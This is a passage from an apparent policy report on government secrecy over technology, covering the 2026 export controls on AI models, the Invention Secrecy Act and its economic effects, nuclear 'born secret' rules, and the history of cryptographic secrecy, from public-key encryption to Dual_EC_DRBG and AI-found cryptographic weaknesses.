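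Few of the critics say the government should have no such power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay days before the letter arrived that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. Anthropic repeated even in its protest on 12 June that officials should be able to stop unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate".

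The practical case for government orders is that regulation is slow and voluntary review has gaps. A model that finds unknown software flaws could do great damage in the months it takes to write a regulation. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers may decline a voluntary review and that a short review may miss a risk. The June order did at least lead to a stronger classifier in under three weeks, although Anthropic maintains that the fault was minor.

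The first objection to how officials used the power is that they set no clear standard. FAI argued in June that nobody knew what a company had to do to win approval for a model as capable as Mythos, and that the administration did not seem to know either. Perfect resistance to jailbreaks can't be the test, because no developer has achieved it. Anthropic warned that requiring it of every developer would halt new releases across the industry. Reddie thinks perfect resistance is unattainable and suggests that the realistic aim is to make misuse harder.

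The decision also received little review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). When so few people make a decision, outsiders can't easily rule out a grudge. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. None of this proves retaliation, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

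Secrecy makes favouritism easier to hide. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. A president could give one political party's committee early access to a new model before an election, or delay a release to help a competitor in which his family has invested.

US allies complained that their companies and agencies lost Fable 5 overnight and had no say in the decision. RUSI expects sudden losses of access like this to strengthen Europe's plans to build its own AI and to push poorer countries towards Chinese open-weight models. If that happens, a legal power meant to keep dangerous capabilities from foreigners will have given them a reason to build or adopt models that the US government can't switch off.

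Most of the proposed remedies would place the power to restrict models under public rules. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The Commerce Department could act sooner under its existing rules. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish an export control for models above stated technical limits, so that every developer could check its own model against them. Officials would then have to disclose at least part of what they consider dangerous, whereas Executive Order 14409 makes the corresponding threshold classified.

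## Secrecy orders on private inventors

The Commerce Department's controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, but federal agencies have kept some private inventions secret for decades under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Act lets them block a patent and forbid the inventor to describe the invention to anyone. Most secret inventions eventually become ordinary patents, so economists have measured what forced secrecy does to private research.

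### From patent application to secrecy order

An inventor who wants a patent must explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it. If the invention is a weapon, that explanation could help an enemy, so the Act gives defence agencies a chance to stop it from coming out:

1. Staff with clearances at the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) compare each new application with the defence agencies' list of sensitive technologies. The current list is classified. Nestor, in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, found inflatable boats and solar generators alongside chemical weapons on the 1971 list, the latest one that the public can read.
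2. USPTO shows any matching application to the agencies concerned.
3. If an agency head believes that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", USPTO must issue a secrecy order.
4. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it as often as it likes.
5. An inventor who deliberately discloses the invention risks two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and the loss of the patent.
6. The inventor can ask USPTO to lift the order. According to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the office sends such petitions to the defence agency to decide, and it expects only about five a year. An inventor who loses can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.
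7. The inventor can claim compensation from the agency for the harm the order did and for any government use of the invention, and can sue if the offer is too low.

A secrecy order does not give the government ownership of the invention. A contractor under an order can still make the invention and sell it to the government, but not to other customers.

A private inventor under a secrecy order may have no government customer to fall back on. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a House Committee on Government Operations investigation of the Act, describes the case of David Pelton Moore, who invented an explosive with a rubber binder. He gave the Navy 20 pounds of it to test in 1948, but the Navy placed no purchase order. By 1955 he had deals pending with the United Mine Workers and with Baltimore investors who planned to build a plant, so he applied for a patent. The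 secrecy order arrived in March 1956 and lasted about a year, and Moore and his lawyer testified that it ended both deals. He never found out which agency had asked for it, and he waited 19 years to learn that the government's test had gone well.

### How many orders are in force

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
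| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The figures up to 2024 are from the USPTO, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The 2025 figures are second-hand. The total and the number imposed on private inventors come from *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney. The counts of new and rescinded orders come from an unsigned web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), evidently updated since its listed date. The figures are at least consistent, since the 2024 total of 6,471, plus 102 new orders and minus 30 rescinded ones, equals the 2025 total of 6,543.

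Over these six years, about one in eight new orders applied to a private inventor, meaning someone who was neither a government employee nor a contractor. The share varies widely, from 43 out of 85 in 2018 (Federation of American Scientists, 2018) to 506 out of 774 in 1991 and none in 2024. The jump in new orders in 2024 came mostly from the Navy and the Air Force, which asked for 281 of the 356.

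Few patent applications receive secrecy orders. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) cites 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. During the Second World War the rate was about one in 25. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts current applications at 600,000 a year, so even the 356 orders of 2024 were about one in 1,700.

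### What wartime secrecy did to private research

In July 1940 Congress gave the USPTO the power to make inventions secret for as long as the national interest required. Any one of four agencies could trigger a secrecy order, but all four had to agree before the USPTO lifted it, and inventors could not appeal. By mid-June 1945 the USPTO had issued 11,182 orders. On 30 August, officials decided to lift nearly all of them on 30 November. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear inventions.

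Gross, an economist at Duke University, used the mass release to measure the effects of secrecy. Most orders ended together, so a secret application from 1940 had usually stayed hidden for about five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared applications hidden for longer and shorter periods, allowing for differences between years and fields. A simple comparison of secret and open patents would have been misleading because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. As a check, he looked at some 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. He identified 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 secret applications from archives, and excluded the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret after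 1945.

He studied firms that had patented before the war and received at least one secrecy order during it, and checked whether they still patented in the same field afterwards. The table shows how much less likely a firm was to do so if officials had made all of its wartime applications in that field secret, rather than almost none.

| Firms | Change in 1946–50, percentage points | Change in 1956–60, percentage points |
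|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −25 |
| Without a contract from the wartime research office | −40 | −26 |
| With such a contract | No significant change | No significant change |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −40 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | No significant change | No significant change |

Firms with the highest rates of secrecy account for most of the effect. Some may have kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets. But Gross thinks many did less research, because a switch to trade secrets should have shown up more among large firms than small ones.

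Other inventors also built less on work that had stayed secret for longer. Among firms without a research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited at least once than those filed in 1940, after the same adjustments. Gross found no such effect for contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers, or for secret patents overall. The missing citations would mostly have come from inventions filed three or four years later. Researchers seem to have skipped a generation of improvements and then caught up, which is less serious than forgetting the inventions altogether.

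To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched Du Pont's chemical catalogues for words that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10 per cent of the words from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost no words from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. This evidence comes from one company, whose customers may have been able to buy similar products elsewhere.

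The orders also seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross tracked new technical words in later patents and in Google's scanned books. Words from secret patents, such as Gross's examples "radar" and "penicillin", spread no faster than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped. But officials were also classifying much related research by other means, so the orders can't explain the whole effect. Nor can counts of published words show whether spies learned of the inventions.

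### How far a wartime result carries

Conditions for inventors were unusual during the war. Patent applications had fallen by nearly half by 1943, the government was buying new technology on a huge scale, and firms could expect secrecy to end when the war ended.

Secrecy orders also reduced later invention in peacetime. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) studied patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that agencies had made secret and later released. Because nobody can cite an invention they can't see, the study looked at the older patents each secret invention had built on, and compared them with similar patents whose successors had stayed public. While an order was in force, 40 per cent fewer new inventions built on the older patents behind the secret invention than on the matched patents, and the loss continued after the agency lifted the order.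 The decline was similar among firms outside the defence industry. The sample leaves out inventions that are still secret, which may include the most important ones.

The results for firms are harder to apply to AI. Frontier developers are large and most have government customers, like the firms that Gross found least affected. But Du Pont had many other products, while Anthropic sells only AI. Among firms whose wartime applications were all made secret, those with pre-war patents in only one field were about 61 percentage points less likely to patent anything in 1946–50, compared with 32 points for more diversified firms. If the government forced secrecy on AI research, start-ups and university groups without a contract would probably suffer first, but a large developer with nothing else to sell might not be protected by its size.

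The wartime record is also some evidence that a technology barred from the public market does not automatically go to the government. Each order came with a letter suggesting that the inventor offer the invention to the government, but many firms without contracts seem to have left the field instead.

### How little review the orders received

According to the House committee's figures for the 1979 fiscal year, USPTO received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. In 200 of those cases, the application already had classification markings when it arrived, so only 43 orders could have surprised the inventor.

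No court had ever examined whether an order was justified. Since 1958 three inventors had taken appeals as far as the Commerce Department, and each time the order ended before the Secretary decided. The yearly renewals had not been much of a check either. The national emergency that President Truman declared in December 1950 kept orders in force without renewal, and it did not fully lapse for this purpose until March 1979. When agencies then had to justify the old orders, they renewed 3,300 of them.

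The committee also found that the power to judge what would harm national security had passed far down the military ranks. One order covered a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles used on the F-111 aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because the technology was no longer new, but the order stayed in force until February 1975. The manufacturer had already told the Air Force that the tiles had commercial uses.

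Few inventors received any money. Inventors had filed 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945, and the department had settled eight and denied ten. Two of the largest settlements went to International Telephone and Telegraph and to General Electric, which could afford to argue for years. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

Court challenges are still rare, according to Nestor. In 2014 Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued over two orders on their work. The government settled by lifting the orders and paying them $63,000. This protected the Act, because the case ended before a judge could rule on whether the Act violated the couple's right to free speech.

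### Why the Act barely reaches AI

The Invention Secrecy Act works through patent applications, but a developer does not need a patent to protect a model's weights. It can keep the weights on its own servers as a trade secret and sell the model's answers.

The Navy made a similar choice with a wartime paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months without losing much speed. The Navy's patent lawyer told Congress in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to work out how to make it within a reasonable time. He said a patent application, by contrast, was "a book which tells the complete story". Customers who use an AI model over the internet have even less to examine than someone with a barrel of the paint.

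AI companies patent some training methods and chip designs, and an agency could make one of those applications secret. The company could not then publish the method, but it might still be able to sell access to a model trained with it, since customers would learn nothing about how the method worked. The order would not affect another company that had discovered the same method and not applied for a patent. When the National Security Agency had an order placed on George Davida's cipher device in 1978, its director said that if Davida had published in an academic journal instead, there would have been "no question of a secrecy order".

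Nestor argues that the Act has become weaker since 2013, when a change in patent law gave inventors more freedom to disclose an invention before applying. An AI researcher can post a paper online and apply for a patent months later, when it is too late for an order to keep the invention secret.

In 2012 the USPTO asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to inventions that matter to the economy, which would have made AI an obvious candidate. Patent lawyers and industry groups replied that inventors would do less research or avoid the US patent system, and the idea did not become law. Officials who discussed keeping the orders in peacetime in August 1945 had also feared driving invention underground. An AI developer could avoid the patent system more easily than most inventors because it loses so little by not patenting.

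### The "born secret" rule

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, restricts nuclear information whether or not anyone applies for a patent. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on producing plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using them to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. People call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. This rule covered the Princeton undergraduate's bomb design.

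The Act also requires anyone whose invention is useful in producing or using nuclear material to report it to the government within 180 days, unless they apply for a patent in that time. A similar requirement for AI would cover training methods that companies now keep as trade secrets.

KMS Industries, a Michigan company, became subject to the rule around 1970, when it tried to develop fusion power by firing lasers at fuel pellets. The physics was close to that of a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission let the company continue at its own expense, under a contract that made the work subject to government secrecy rules. The company later ran short of private money and came to depend on federal contracts. Its private research ended up inside a closed government programme because the law forbade the company to work outside it.

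### The Progressive case

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government learned of the article before publication and asked a federal court to block it.

Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction in March 1979. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren treated this case differently, partly because the Atomic Energy Act expressly lets the government ask for an injunction and partly because a mistake could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

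The magazine appealed, but other people were working out the same design. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from an amateur researcher that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published the article in its November issue. The injunction had delayed it by about six months. No appeals court ruled on whether the government can constitutionally declare a private person's own ideas secret.

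### Proposals to classify AI research

Some people have suggested treating AI the same way. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, said in December 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI, as the government had classified parts of physics during the Cold War. This is his own account of a private meeting, and he opposed the administration's AI policy. Mark and Scher's paper on governing AI research also discusses classifying dangerous work done in private companies.

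The wartime evidence offers some support for such a rule. Government secrecy seems to have kept thousands of inventions out of print for years, and keeping a dangerous AI capability secret for even two years would give people time to build defences. But officials would have to define what was secret. In 1946 nearly everyone who knew how to build a nuclear weapon had worked for a government, and few people needed that knowledge for anything else. By contrast, researchers around the world have published most of the basic methods of AI, and developers use the same methods to train models to translate documents and to find software flaws.

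A narrower rule might cover only the weights of the most capable models, or methods for removing their safeguards. It would be easier to define and would hide less ordinary research. Like KMS, every company holding such weights would then depend on government permission, even if releasing a model carried no risk of a lawsuit.

### The five questions

1. Who had the capability first? Private inventors did in the cases of Moore and the Damnjanovics. Most secrecy orders, however, cover work by government employees and contractors, which was never certain to reach the public. Nuclear weapons began in a government programme, and Morland worked out part of what it already knew.
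2. What made it secret? An agency's opinion is enough for a secrecy order, and the statute itself is enough for nuclear weapons data. Neither needs a contract or the company's agreement.
3. How long did the secrecy last? Among the orders that de Rassenfosse and colleagues studied, the most common length was one year and the average was 4.1 years. In 1980 four applications filed between 1933 and 1940 were still secret. An order's length is not the same as a technical lead, though, because rivals may have made the same invention in the meantime.
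4. Who outside could check? Hardly anyone could. USPTO's required annual report to Congress did not mention invention secrecy at all, and the House committee learned of two applications so sensitive that even patent examiners with clearances could not read them. Congress could still investigate, as it did in 1980, and publicity helped Davida, whose order ended within two months.
5. Was legal cost on public use the cause? It was not in any of these cases. Moore had buyers waiting and would have sold to them if the government had let him. KMS comes closest, since it accepted government control in order to keep working, but it faced a prohibition that it could not pay its way out of. These cases are evidence of what happens when the law forbids disclosure, and they give little reason to expect the same from lawsuits or fines.

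## Secret and public research in cryptography

Governments did nearly all the serious research on codes and ciphers until the 1970s, when universities and companies began working on it too. After that, secret agencies and public researchers often worked on the same problems without sharing results. The agencies have since disclosed enough dates to show how far ahead they were. US officials also tried to slow public research with secrecy orders, export rules and requests to withhold papers, so this history shows how researchers and companies respond to that kind of pressure.

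### Public-key encryption

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key. An army with thousands of radios had to print keys, guard them and deliver them by hand. James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, doubted that a shared key was necessary. He had read a wartime Bell Labs report about a telephone on which the listener added noise to the line and subtracted it at his own end. An eavesdropper heard only noise, and the speaker needed no secret. In January 1970 Ellis showed that written messages could in principle work the same way. The receiver would hand out one key for locking messages and keep another for unlocking them, but Ellis couldn't find the mathematics to do it.

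Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found it in November 1973. His method relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but working out which primes produced the result is very hard. A slightly more general version is now called RSA. Here is a toy example:

1. The receiver picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3.
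2. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 4³ = 64, the coded message is 31.
3. The receiver uses the primes to find an exponent that undoes the cubing. It is 7, because 3 × 7 is one more than a multiple of (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.
4. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the original number.

An eavesdropper who knows only 33 and 3 has to find the primes first. That takes a second for 33, but no publicly known method can do it on existing computers when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

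Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, worked on how two people could agree on a secret over an open line. He described one method in January 1974 and a simpler one in August 1976. In the simpler method, the two people openly choose a prime, say 11, and a base, say 2. One secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends 5, the remainder when 2⁴ = 16 is divided by 11. The first person then cubes the 5, the second raises the 8 to the power 4, and each divides the result by 11. Both get a remainder of 4, which they now share without either having sent it.

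Public researchers knew nothing of this. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a way for strangers to agree on a key, but his teacher did not see the point. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption and the simpler of Williamson's two methods. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA in April 1977.

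GCHQ told the NSA about its discoveries but made little early use of them, partly because computers were too slow. It did not disclose them publicly until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then, web browsers were using the public versions to protect credit card numbers. Ellis had told Diffie privately in the 1980s that people outside GCHQ had done far more with the idea than the agency had.

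### Differential cryptanalysis

The longest well-documented lead concerns a method of breaking ciphers. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that the US government adopted in 1976 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each of which mixes in part of the key and replaces small groups of bits according to fixed tables.

Differential cryptanalysis works by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and watching what happens to the difference. A cipher of this type mixes in the key k by an operation called exclusive or, written ⊕, which flips some of the message's bits. If two messages x and y go through the same step, their difference afterwards is

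(x ⊕ k) ⊕ (y ⊕ k) = x ⊕ y

The key cancels out, so an attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key. The replacement tables disturb the difference, but if they turn one difference into another more often than chance would, an attacker with many pairs can use the pattern to work out bits of the key.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, published differential cryptanalysis in 1990 and used it to break several ciphers. DES, the US encryption standard, held up surprisingly well, and even their improved attack of 1992 needed 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) messages chosen by the attacker. Small changes to the cipher's substitution tables made it much weaker. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design, explained in IBM's research journal in 1994 that IBM's team had known of the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. The NSA also knew of the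 attack. After talking to the agency, IBM kept the reasons for its design secret because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers.

The secrecy protected American code-breaking but harmed cipher designers elsewhere. In 1987 researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published a fast cipher called FEAL, which turned out to be very weak against differential attacks. The researchers might well have designed it differently if IBM had published its design criteria.

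The secrecy also made it hard to tell good official advice from bad. The tables were strong, though critics suspected the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. But according to an internal NSA history, the agency also pressed for a 48-bit key and settled for 56 bits. Critics had warned from the start that 56 bits were too few, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days by trying possible keys.

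### How long the secret leads lasted

| Discovery | Known in secret | Found in public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| Encryption based on prime factors | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years and 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | January 1974; simpler method in August 1976 | November 1976 | Under 3 years; 3 months for the simpler method |
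| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |
| A flaw in the hash function SHA | By 1995 | 1998 | About 3 years |

The last case shows how fixing a secret flaw can help outsiders find it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and a good one makes it infeasible to find two files with the same fingerprint. The NSA designed SHA, which NIST published in 1993. Two years later the government issued a corrected version with one extra step, and said only that the change fixed a flaw. Anyone could compare the two versions to see where to look for the flaw. In 1998 two French researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack that worked on the old version but not the new one.

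The table covers only secrets that came out, so the typical lead may have been longer. But the agencies were not ahead on everything. DES was less resistant to linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published in 1993. Coppersmith's account contains no sign that the designers had prepared for it.

### Official pressure on public research

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private member of the engineers' society IEEE, warned the society that its authors might be breaking arms export law. The law covered technical data on encryption, and foreigners would attend the society's October conference at Cornell University, where Hellman's group at Stanford was due to present papers. A Stanford lawyer told Hellman that the university would defend him if the government prosecuted, but advised against letting his students speak, since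 a long court case could damage a new career. So Hellman read out the papers of Merkle and Stephen Pohlig while they stood beside him. At MIT, Rivest and his colleagues held back thousands of copies of their RSA paper for several months while lawyers looked into the question.

A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. In May 1978 the Justice Department privately advised the White House that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas on cryptography would violate the First Amendment. The researchers did not learn of this advice until 1980, so for two years they faced a legal risk from rules that the government's lawyers thought it could not enforce against such publication.

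In April 1978 the NSA had secrecy orders placed on two private inventions. One was a cipher device for computer data, designed by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio, invented by Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle. Davida's chancellor protested publicly, and the Commerce Department lifted Davida's order in June. Nicolai and his partners also went to the press and got their order lifted in October. None of the inventors is known to have offered their device to the government instead, and the NSA seems to have wanted mainly to keep good scramblers off the market.

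The NSA also tried paying for research. In 1980 Adleman, one of RSA's three inventors, asked the National Science Foundation for a grant and learned that the NSA wanted to fund part of the work. He refused because he feared the agency could then classify his results. After he complained publicly, the foundation funded him. The NSA's offer resembled the path the claim predicts, since it gave a researcher in a legally risky field a government sponsor. Adleman could turn it down because he had another source of money.

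Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then asked for a formal way to see papers before publication. In 1981, a committee convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented. The agency could ask an author to change or withdraw a paper but could not force the author to comply. Some researchers mailed the NSA a copy at the same time as they mailed copies to colleagues, so the review could not delay them.

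The limits of this arrangement became clear in 1989. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had designed two ciphers, and the company showed his paper to the NSA, which asked Xerox not to publish it. An outside reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year.

### Export limits on strong encryption

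The pressure on products lasted longer and had more effect. US law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 the government approved most mass-market software quickly if the keys were no longer than 40 bits, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Netscape therefore made two editions of its browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message from the weaker edition in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and two supercomputers.

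Lotus, the maker of the office software Notes, made a different bargain with the government. In 1996 it began exporting a version with 64-bit keys, but it encrypted 24 bits of every key so that only the NSA could read them. The NSA had to search for only the other 40 bits, while other eavesdroppers had to search for all 64. Of the cases in this history, this comes closest to the law pushing a company towards the government. But Lotus kept selling to the public, and it gave the government a way into its customers' messages.

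Officials also tried to supply the encryption themselves. In 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack and left copies of every chip's key with two government agencies. Because critics could not see the cipher, the government let five outside experts examine it in secret, and they reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Few private customers bought the chip. After the NSA published Skipjack in 1998, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov soon found a shortcut that worked on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds. The panel had been right about the full cipher, but its members had only weeks to study it, and the public could not learn from their report how small the safety margin was.

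As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and in 1992 the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish it. He challenged the export rules in court in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech, and in May 1999 a panel of the appeals court for the western states agreed by two votes to one that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The decision therefore set no binding precedent, though another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

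In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail encryption with keys of any length to all but a few embargoed countries after a single technical review. It did so partly because of court losses and partly because the restrictions were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreigners. A survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries by June 1999, and 167 of them used strong ciphers.

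Some of the work had moved abroad by then. Two programmers in Australia wrote SSLeay, free software that became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the internet still uses to secure connections. In 1999 the American company RSA hired them and opened an Australian branch so it could sell strong encryption abroad without a US licence. American researchers mostly stayed in the US and kept publishing, while companies sold weaker products or developed strong ones overseas.

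The US agency NIST held an open contest to replace DES and in 2000 chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. In 2003 the NSA approved this cipher, now called AES, for Top Secret information, while the public continued to use it.

Many servers continued to accept the old weak keys after the export limits ended. In 2015, researchers found that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using these keys. They named the attack FREAK.

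### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, so computers need a good source of random numbers. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating them. The NSA had written one of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG, and promoted it.

The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that satisfy a certain equation. There is a rule for adding points, so anyone can multiply a point by a whole number. Working backwards from the result to find the multiplier is infeasible if the curve is large enough. The standard fixed two points, P and Q. If s is the generator's secret internal number, and x(...) means the first coordinate of a point, each step does two things:

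- It outputs x(sQ), after dropping 16 bits.
- It replaces s with x(sP).

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person sees an output, tries the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recovers the point sQ. Multiplying by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next internal number. With a little more output, the person can tell which guess was right. From then on, they can predict everything the generator produces, including other people's keys, even though the output looks random to everyone else.

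Public researchers quickly noticed that a trapdoor was possible. Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom had described this kind of trapdoor in a patent application in 2005, before NIST published the standard. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained at a conference how it would work with the standard's points. They did not accuse anyone, and could not have proved that anyone knew d. The standard included an optional way to generate new points, but most users were likely to keep the ones supplied.

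The method stayed in the standard even after the problem was detected. In September 2013, newspapers reported on NSA documents, leaked by Edward Snowden, that described a programme to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using the method and dropped it in 2014. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied ever knowingly weakening a product. Nobody has published the number d, so the case against the NSA still rests on the method's design, the leaks and the agency's role in writing the standard.

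The network equipment maker Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own value of Q. In 2012 an intruder broke into Juniper's code and changed that value, which would have let the intruder read customers' private connections. Juniper discovered the change only in 2015. A backdoor that one government has arranged can thus help a different attacker, even one who never learns the original secret.

The episode suggests that public access can help outsiders find a flaw but may not be enough to get it fixed. Outsiders found the possible trapdoor within about a year because the standard included the full method. But they could not get NIST to act for another six years, because only the NSA knew how the points had been chosen.

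### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but judged that they posed no immediate, widespread threat. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch would not remove them. They do not affect NIST's newer standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

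The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates. They are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic had been much more open just months earlier. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described in detail attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. The company also published research on newer encryption methods on 30 November. It appears to publish attacks that don't threaten systems people rely on, and to report the others to the government first.

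Outsiders have tried to work out what the companies found, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several early reactions. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the programming language Go, infers that the discovery probably breaks or greatly weakens 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of internet traffic. He bases this on the NSA's guidance, which accepts some older methods as stopgaps but leaves out those curves. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, received a briefing and then told people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA are affected. As with SHA in 1995, officials can hardly tell people what to replace without hinting at what is wrong.

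*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one of the 256-bit curves was "broken". Cryptographers use that word for any attack that is faster than trying every key, even if the attack is impractical. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

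The NSA may already have known about the attack. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, points out that the agency dropped the main 256-bit curve from its list of approved algorithms in 2015 while keeping larger ones. If it did so because it knew of the attack, its lead over public researchers lasted at least 11 years, and the public relied on a weak method throughout. But the agency could have preferred larger keys out of general caution, and Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can settle the question.

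The government is now trying to control the research as well as the results. According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it, and it was unclear whether all of them had agreed. According to the summary in Constantin (2026), *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, Reuters reported the same day that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, and that new rules could require security clearances and let the NSA see findings first. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the agency was considering limits on commercial users' use of AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. These rules were still proposals on 7 December.

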